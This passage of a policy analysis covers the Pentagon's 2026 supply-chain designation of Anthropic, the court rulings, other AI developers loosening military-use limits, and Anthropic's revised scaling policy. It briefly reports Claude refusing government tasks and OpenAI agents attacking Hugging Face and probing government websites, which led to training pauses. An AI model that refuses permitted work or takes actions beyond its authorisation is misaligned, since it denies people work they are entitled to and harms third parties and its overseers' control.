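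Katsas and Rao accepted much weaker evidence, partly because they were applying the other law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law-firm analysis critical of the ruling, they found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. They also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved these problems. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model.

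Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must involve malice because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. The majority disagreed, and the wording partly supports them, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it. Without a limit of this kind, the law seems to reach every supplier that can update its software.

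The judges also disagreed about how much proof a court should require. Lin wanted a concrete reason to expect sabotage. The majority thought it was Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks from a new technology, even when the feared event was hypothetical. Their approach has some appeal in wartime, when an undetected fault in a military system could kill people and a supplier's intentions are hard to prove. But if a theoretical ability to alter a product is enough, it is hard to see what evidence a supplier could offer in its defence.

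### Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for speaking out?

The First Amendment bars the government from retaliating against a company for what it says on matters of public concern. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the Pentagon's actions. The government could then answer that it would have done the same anyway.

Lin thought officials had more or less stated their motive. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum cited its conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown. Officials punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's public statement, although the two limits had been in place for two years. They also announced the punishment before preparing the findings meant to justify it. Lin doubted that Michael really feared sabotage, since he was finishing a contract with Anthropic when he sent his "very close" email on 4 March.

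The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It had acted only after the refusal, and had kept negotiating after the company's public statements. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered real harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two because, in its view, Hegseth was responding to the failure of the talks. In April, the same judges had called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for the determination, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

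The ultimatum is the best evidence for the majority's view. Hegseth named the penalty on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term. Lin inferred from a later government filing that signing would not have saved the company, but Hegseth had offered to spare it if it signed.

Even so, Michael's memorandum makes it hard to accept that Anthropic's speech played no part. Amodei had also been making his case publicly for weeks before the ultimatum. The refusal probably triggered the penalty, and the public argument probably made it harsher.

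The courts were also judging different actions. Lin reviewed the posts of 27 February, which contained insults and a ban on all commerce with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion under section 4713. This explains only part of the disagreement, because Lin also treated the formal section 3252 designation as retaliation.

Michael gave his own explanation in a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes at length. He said Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service ruled out things the department needed, such as battlefield management and weapons development. These examples don't match the two limits that Lin describes. His answer supports the majority on motive, since he blamed the terms and not the criticism. But it helps Anthropic on what counts as a supply-chain risk, because he described a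 supplier that won't sell what the military wants and didn't suggest that it might tamper with its product.

### Could the Pentagon act without warning?

Anthropic first learned the factual basis for its designation from the lawsuit. Lin held that the Pentagon should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before designating it, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about whether it could reach into installed models. She relied on an 18 August decision in which the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally let a company respond before labelling it a security risk. That case concerned Hesai, which the government had listed as a Chinese military company.

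Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards in section 3252. Hegseth's letters to Congress were identical and did not discuss milder measures. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael made the assessment while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit majority excused the lack of warning because of the emergency. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, and Anthropic did eventually get to respond. War is a better reason for haste than anything Lin had found. But the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Anthropic pointed out the contradiction. The department could fairly say that replacing a model during a war takes time, but if it could safely use Claude for another six months, it could probably also have given the company a few days to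 respond.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the majority's interpretation gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also claimed that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings by the Supreme Court, the D.C. Circuit and Lin. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic accused the judges of stretching a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor.

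The brief about Mythos that MeriTalk reported supported this petition. Seventeen former national security officials filed it on 20 October. Former senior national security officials had already filed a brief for Anthropic with the panel on 22 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. The panel knew that the government was still working with Anthropic but dismissed that work as limited.

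According to Foretek (2026), the government answered on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The novelty of the designation counts against that claim, but courts of appeals do reserve full rehearings for exceptional cases.

The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and on 2 December the court declined to rehear a ruling that let the Trump administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). But four judges in that case said that new government disclosures had made the facts behind the ruling outdated,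 so the denial is only weak evidence of how they will handle Anthropic's petition.

### The limits survived, but the military business did not

The threat of exclusion did not make Anthropic give up its usage restrictions. The company kept both through the ultimatum, the designations and the defeat in September.

However, the Pentagon's demands did change Anthropic's terms, since the company had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions during the talks. The two sides may also have been close to a compromise on 4 March. Without the draft language, we can't tell whether that contract would have kept the two limits intact or only in name.

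Anthropic lost most of its military business. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, and by September had moved most of the department's classified AI work elsewhere. When asked in November whether the department used Claude at all, Michael said it did not for "war activities". The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is an exception. Anthropic kept the two limits as company policy, but they applied to much less military work.

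### What the rulings would mean for another developer

Under Lin's reasoning, the Pentagon could refuse to buy a model from a developer with a similar limit, or end its contract, but should not blacklist the developer for refusing to change its terms. This protection would cover a company that refused quietly as well as one that spoke out, because section 3252 requires a risk of hostile subversion in both cases. As a district court decision, Lin's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

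The D.C. Circuit's ruling would leave a developer much more exposed. By the majority's reasoning, every frontier developer could "manipulate" its product, because it trains its own models and releases new versions. A developer could be exposed even without a Pentagon contract, because other contractors may have built its model into their systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying. Challenges under the 2018 Act go to the D.C. Circuit, so the next developer would have to argue its case under this interpretation unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

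A future case might turn out differently because the majority relied on a war, a failed negotiation and earlier refusals by Claude. In peacetime the Pentagon would find it harder to justify skipping advance notice, and a developer might use the notice period to correct factual mistakes before the exclusion took effect. The ruling doesn't revive Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic. Contractors may have to stop using an excluded model in their government work, but whether they must also stop using it for ordinary office functions would depend on the case.

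It could be riskier for a developer to sign an "any lawful use" clause and train its model to refuse the uses it objects to than to state those limits openly in the contract. The majority counted Claude's past refusals as evidence against Anthropic, and the Pentagon could more plausibly describe a restriction hidden in a model's training as manipulation.

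## What did other developers do with their limits on military use?

Anthropic's main competitors had begun to loosen their limits on military work well before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" in January 2026. OpenAI dropped a general ban in January 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence users that November, and Google withdrew a pledge against weapons in February 2025. There is no public evidence that a government demanded any of these changes. There is a stronger case that state pressure influenced the 2026 contracts, because OpenAI and Google signed theirs after the Pentagon had shown what it would do to a supplier that refused.

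### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Google made its pledge after employees protested against its contract work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the following month.

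Google decided not to renew the contract, and days later it published AI principles listing four kinds of technology that it "will not design or deploy". These included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms".

Google's pledge was narrower than a ban on military work. Pichai said the company would still help armed forces with cybersecurity and training, according to SecurityWeek. He didn't specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. By April 2024, Google's principles page included the warning that "this list may evolve".

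Even so, the pledge led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory (Turner 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). Palantir took up the Maven work after Google left, and its Maven system now helps military staff identify targets.

### OpenAI and Meta relax their bans

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" (The Intercept, 2024). The new policy still barred users from acting to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer mentioned the military. An army clerk who used ChatGPT to summarise a report would have broken only the old rule.

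A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*. That doesn't explain much, because the ban on "military and warfare" already was. A better explanation came within a week, when OpenAI vice president Anna Makanju said at Davos that the company was working with the Defense Department on cybersecurity tools (NBC San Diego). Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* pointed to the lucrative defence market that the change opened. By October, OpenAI was courting military and security customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). The evidence suggests that OpenAI acted out of commercial interest, with the state as an attractive customer.

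Meta kept its ban but made an exception. The acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. It argued that American open models had to prevail over Chinese ones.

Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta's ban had not stopped them, and the company couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. The ban had therefore mostly restrained users who respected the licence, such as American contractors. Rivalry with China explains Meta's change better than it explains the other developers' changes, although Meta also had commercial reasons for wanting American agencies to build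 on its models.

### Google withdraws the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its list of forbidden technologies with a promise to weigh each case. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote in *Responsible AI* that Google would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks".

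Both phrases echo the old list, which ruled out technology that violated those legal principles and required the same weighing where there was a material risk of harm. But the new text has no equivalent of the specific bans on weapons and surveillance. Outsiders can check whether a company has built something it promised not to build more easily than they can check whether it weighed the benefits and risks honestly.

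Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless organisations build on, and there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in which democracies should lead. They clearly meant China, though they didn't name it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. The timing is weak evidence of state pressure, because a company seeking government business would behave the same way. OpenAI and Meta had already opened their models to the military, so Google's pledge had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

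Beliefs at Google may also have changed somewhat. Hassabis has argued that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. But according to Turner, Hassabis also told staff that the principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the deletion of two prohibitions.

### Do OpenAI's limits go beyond the law?

Late on 27 February 2026, hours after Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified network. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* described his conditions as the same two Anthropic had insisted on. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use "for all lawful purposes", so critics asked whether OpenAI's limits rule out anything the law permits.

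The weapons clause seems to add little to existing rules. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Pentagon policy doesn't require human control over a weapon, neither does the clause. The contract cites the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing and senior review but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The limit on high-stakes automated decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need human approval.

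The surveillance clause became stronger after a public backlash. At first it prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

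Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. By mentioning bought data, the amended contract therefore appears to forbid something the law allows. But it also begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers could use to argue for a narrower reading. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for surveillance that picks up Americans by accident.

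OpenAI says its limits would survive a change in the law because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording supports this only in part, because it cites the weapons directive by date but gives no date for "law, regulation, or Department policy". An unpublished clause might settle the point.

OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It hosts the models in the cloud, runs its own filters, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. It also says it can independently verify that its limits are followed, and that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. If this is accurate, OpenAI can see and block more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov, and the Pentagon accepted this greater technical control in the same week that it designated Anthropic over fears of interference.

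Cloud hosting is a weaker safeguard against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that such weapons would need a model on the device, but a model in a data centre could select a target and pass the coordinates to a drone running much simpler software. To stop this, OpenAI's filters would have to detect it, and its managers would then have to confront the Pentagon after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

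OpenAI said it signed because the armed forces needed strong models against adversaries who were adopting AI, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation. But Altman later apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", which suggests he saw a commercial opening. OpenAI was also under state pressure, since Hegseth's memorandum applied to every supplier. It is less clear that this pressure made OpenAI give up a limit, because the company had no earlier classified contract to weaken.

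### Google's classified contract

In mid-April 2026, Google was still asking for limits on military use. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) reports that the company proposed language against domestic surveillance and against autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, while accepting "all lawful uses".

Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon by the end of the month. TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) gives the known terms, which a person described to The Information and Reuters couldn't verify. Under those terms, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", but the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no "right to control or veto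 lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires the company to help change its safety filters when the government asks.

Google therefore seems to have got the contract to mention its subjects, but not to set binding rules on them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to contain some guarantee against mass surveillance and that Google's did not. Google's duty to change its filters is probably the larger concession. Google would have to help remove a safeguard that interfered with a lawful use, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances.

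The evidence for state pressure is stronger for Google's agreement than for any of the earlier changes. Google signed two months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, as Hegseth's July deadline approached. Turner had warned managers that government contracts and antitrust cases left the company exposed. But Google had removed its public ban a year before Hegseth's memorandum, and it told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. It might have accepted similar terms without any threat, because its own pledge was gone and OpenAI had already signed.

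Google still limits some military work. Turner reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. A review can catch a project that is obviously about weapons, but it can't catch weapons uses of a general-purpose model on a classified network, because Google may never learn what the Pentagon uses the model for.

### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to terms similar to OpenAI's, according to Nolan, but their contracts aren't public. None of them had a pledge as well known as Google's to withdraw.

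Microsoft said in October 2018, a few months after Google's retreat from Maven, that it would continue to sell its technology to the US military. Its chief executive kept to this in 2019 when employees objected to an army contract for augmented-reality headsets. But in September 2025 the company cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft accepted the Pentagon's terms for itself but opposed Anthropic's punishment, filing a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit in 2026.

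Amazon's published AI policy barred customers from using its services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. It is not known whether its classified agreement keeps that rule. xAI had made no prominent promise about military work. Commercial interest is enough to explain all three companies' agreements, although their wording came from the Pentagon's demand.

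### What the protests achieved

In 2018 Google's employees got the company to leave a military contract and adopt a public pledge on weapons, though the pledge lasted less than seven years. Later protests achieved less. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly five per cent of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google removed the pledge nine months later.

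The clearest success in 2026 was at OpenAI, where employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior person resigned. Within three days of signing, the company announced its surveillance amendment, the one clause that may go beyond existing law. Pressure from staff and customers together seems to have produced it.

At Google, Turner helped organise a petition from about 250 employees to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean and others at Google then signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Turner quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials took this as a sign that Google might back out of a contract again. The protest may therefore have delayed the deal by making Google look unreliable.

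Opposition inside Google didn't stop the deal. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of employees signed a letter in April asking Pichai to refuse classified work. The letter eventually gathered around a thousand signatures. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, never gave him an assessment.

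Turner resigned in June. So did a Google director, who accused management of having lost its moral compass (Collins 2026). Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Dean left in August, but Turner notes that nothing public ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Google has not announced any change to the contract in response.

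Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, thinks layoffs have weakened tech workers and that Google made organising harder by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Giving in to staff had also become riskier for companies. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose one contract, but by 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon's terms could be designated a supply-chain risk.

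### Supplier substitution

Competition also weakens a protest inside one company, because the government can buy elsewhere. Suppose a government needs one willing supplier out of five, and each supplier refuses with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is that probability multiplied by itself five times:

| Chance that each supplier refuses | Chance that all five refuse | Chance that the government finds a supplier |
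|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 3% | about 97% |
| 90% | about 59% | about 41% |

Even if every company were 90 per cent likely to refuse, the government would find a supplier about two times in five. Each would have to be about 87 per cent likely to refuse for there to be an even chance that all of them did. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely any company is to refuse.

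Real companies also watch one another. If all five bound themselves to a joint decision with a 50 per cent chance of refusal, the government would have no supplier half the time, instead of 3 per cent of the time if each decided independently. But such a pact would be hard to maintain. A company that broke it could take the whole contract, the government could threaten members one at a time, and competition law might treat an agreement not to sell as an illegal boycott.

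But in early 2026, each acceptance made the next one easier to justify. Altman publicly supported Anthropic's two limits and then signed his own deal. By April, Google could argue that refusing would achieve little because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, so it probably overstates the chance of a united refusal.

One supplier's clear lead in quality has the opposite effect. If only one model can do the job, the government has to deal with that company, and a 50 per cent chance of refusal is a 50 per cent chance of having no supplier. With two adequate models from companies that decide independently, that chance falls to 25 per cent. A lead therefore gives a developer bargaining power until competitors catch up, but it also gives the government more reason to coerce the developer than to replace it.

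Developers also have options between refusing and accepting, as OpenAI's contract shows. But a government with several suppliers can send each task to one whose terms permit it. If OpenAI's filters block a use that Google's contract allows, the Pentagon can try Gemini. The limits on military use then depend on the least restrictive supplier whose model is good enough.

### The changes compared

| Company | Old limit | New limit | Probable cause |
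|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | No published list of forbidden military uses | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Staff protest |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" use | No weapons development or harm to others | Commercial interest |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military use of Llama | Exception for US defence agencies and their contractors | Rivalry with China, and commercial interest |
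| Google, February 2025 | The 2018 bans on weapons and surveillance | Case-by-case weighing of benefits and risks | Commercial competition and rivalry with China; perhaps some change of belief |
| OpenAI, February–March 2026 | No earlier classified contract | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions | Commercial opportunity and state pressure; staff and customers strengthened the surveillance clause |
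| Google, April 2026 | Case-by-case weighing | Any lawful government purpose, with non-binding limits (reported) | State pressure and commercial competition |
| xAI, 2026 | No prominent pledge on military work | Any lawful use (reported) | Commercial interest, on terms set by the Pentagon |
| Microsoft, 2026 | No general ban; policy of supplying the US military since 2018 | Similar terms (reported) | Commercial interest, on terms set by the Pentagon |
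| Amazon, 2026 | No lethal function in a weapon without human control | Similar terms (reported); fate of the old rule unknown | Commercial interest, on terms set by the Pentagon |

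## Has state pressure weakened commitments on catastrophic risk?

The Pentagon's contracts settled what its staff could do with models that companies had already built. A safety framework covers the earlier decision of whether to train or release a model that might help someone cause mass deaths or escape its developer's control. Anthropic dropped the best-known promise of this kind on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. If the Pentagon caused that too, its influence reached well beyond military contracts.

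### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. Anthropic acknowledged, in a sentence quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was firmer, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood the policy to mean that if Anthropic's models outran its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

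Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the policy's 2026 version, believes the filters would be weaker without something like the policy (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). A critic replied that about ten hours' work would still get past any model's safeguards, though he said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

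The higher levels were a bigger problem. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, but people generally took them to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed hackers. The research organisation RAND had called the strictest version of this security "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. The pledge had placed fairly little burden on the company so far, but he saw no way to meet the higher requirements in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

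### What replaced it

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic must still publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing how dangerous its models are and what it has done about it. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but none of Anthropic's models required this when the policy came out.

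Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which the US government prioritized competitiveness over safety. Third, one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. PC Gamer reports a related argument from the policy, that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

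Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. Such pressure is a drawback of strict rules, but it is also a reason to have someone else run the tests, which Anthropic could have tried before giving up the pause.

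Many readers felt that Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that the company might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The critics are more convincing about what people were led to believe, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to the loss of firm commitments but thinks that breaking them openly shows more integrity than breaking them quietly later.

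### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

The case for a connection rests on timing. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out that Anthropic dropped the pledge on the day the news about Hegseth broke, and NDTV also reported the two stories together. CNN's Duffy and Eadicicco reported that the policy change was "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon talks, but their source may have had an interest in saying so.

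The drafting dates are better evidence. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, months before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" and before Anthropic had its $200 million contract. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates one of the new goals to 19 February 2026, five days before the ultimatum. That date alone proves little, since the two sides had been arguing since the autumn, but nobody could have written the new policy, its roadmap and its first risk report in response to a meeting held on the day they were published. These dates come from Anthropic and one of its employees, so they aren't independent, but Karnofsky published his account to an audience that included many people who knew the company well and were angry with it.

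The change also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for, since Hegseth's demand concerned military use, not training. Amodei refused that demand two days later, so he probably didn't mean the new policy to placate the Pentagon.

Anthropic had also loosened the policy before, in an episode that no government demand explains. In 2023 it promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 without defining level 4 in the promised detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise, and that it did define capability thresholds for level 4.

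The dispute could have affected when Anthropic published the new policy or how it worded the announcement. There is no evidence for this, and Karnofsky says he wanted the change to happen much sooner.

### Promises that depend on rivals

By 2026 Anthropic's two main competitors had already made their frameworks depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

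OpenAI can't make the adjustment secretly, which gives critics a chance to object. But once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk, so the test of added harm becomes easier to pass when the danger is already high. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival's also doesn't help much if the rival has almost none.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that some safeguards are far less valuable to society unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether other organisations do the same. This provision is vaguer than OpenAI's, which includes a list of conditions.

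If every developer may relax its commitments when another does, the least careful developer that can build a dangerous model has great influence over the rest. Neither clause mentions a government's wishes. Both companies also adopted their clauses before signing their 2025 Pentagon contracts, and long before Hegseth's memorandum.

### Which explanation fits?

State pressure, competition and the lack of binding rules could each weaken developers' commitments, but we should expect different evidence in each case.

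| Explanation | What we should see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| State pressure | Companies drop a promise after officials demand it, and companies that face no demand keep theirs | No known demand to drop the pause; OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weaker promises earlier |
| Competition | Companies make promises conditional on rivals, and avoid long delays that rivals don't share | Conditional clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Anthropic cited rivals |
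| No binding rules | Companies loosen promises as they become costly, without a penalty, but keep doing what the law requires | Anthropic dropped the pause before it became costly; it still publishes what the law requires |

Of the possible explanations for the weakened commitments, competition fits best. Engadget reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. As one commenter pointed out, he and Amodei also had a financial interest in Anthropic staying ahead, so concern for either safety or revenue would have led to the same decision.

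Anthropic could change its policy because no binding rule prevented it, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic meets those requirements in a document separate from its policy. None of them requires a company to pause when a rival's model is dangerous or its own safeguards are late. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but still publishes, as we would expect if legal requirements help keep commitments in place. But the company also believes in publishing, so we can't tell how much the law contributed.

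The US government probably did contribute to the end of the pledge, but through its unwillingness to regulate, which is almost the reverse of absorption. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier defence of the pledge the critics had quoted, said in the same discussion that such policies were always supposed to become law. He now considers that "extremely unlikely". A law would have removed the main objection to stopping, because rivals would have had to stop too.

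Karnofsky gives the political climate less weight than Anthropic does. He says the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026, and that he was mainly correcting a badly designed policy. If he is right, the new goals should work better than the old ones. There is a little early support for this. Anthropic had promised to develop a method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined, and it reported finishing in October 2026, almost three months early. But the company chose the goal and judged the result itself, and a promise to meet a goal it had "moderate confidence" of reaching is much easier to keep than a promise to stop training.

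### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its development because of a policy like this, but within months both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late September the Associated Press reported a wider pause, covering the training of OpenAI's latest models, after agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

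Anthropic announced on 30 November, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that it had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

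The company is using the delay to make its weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even a year with six weeks of no progress would produce about 77 per cent more progress than a year at the old speed. The real loss would be smaller, since much research continues while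 pretraining is on hold.

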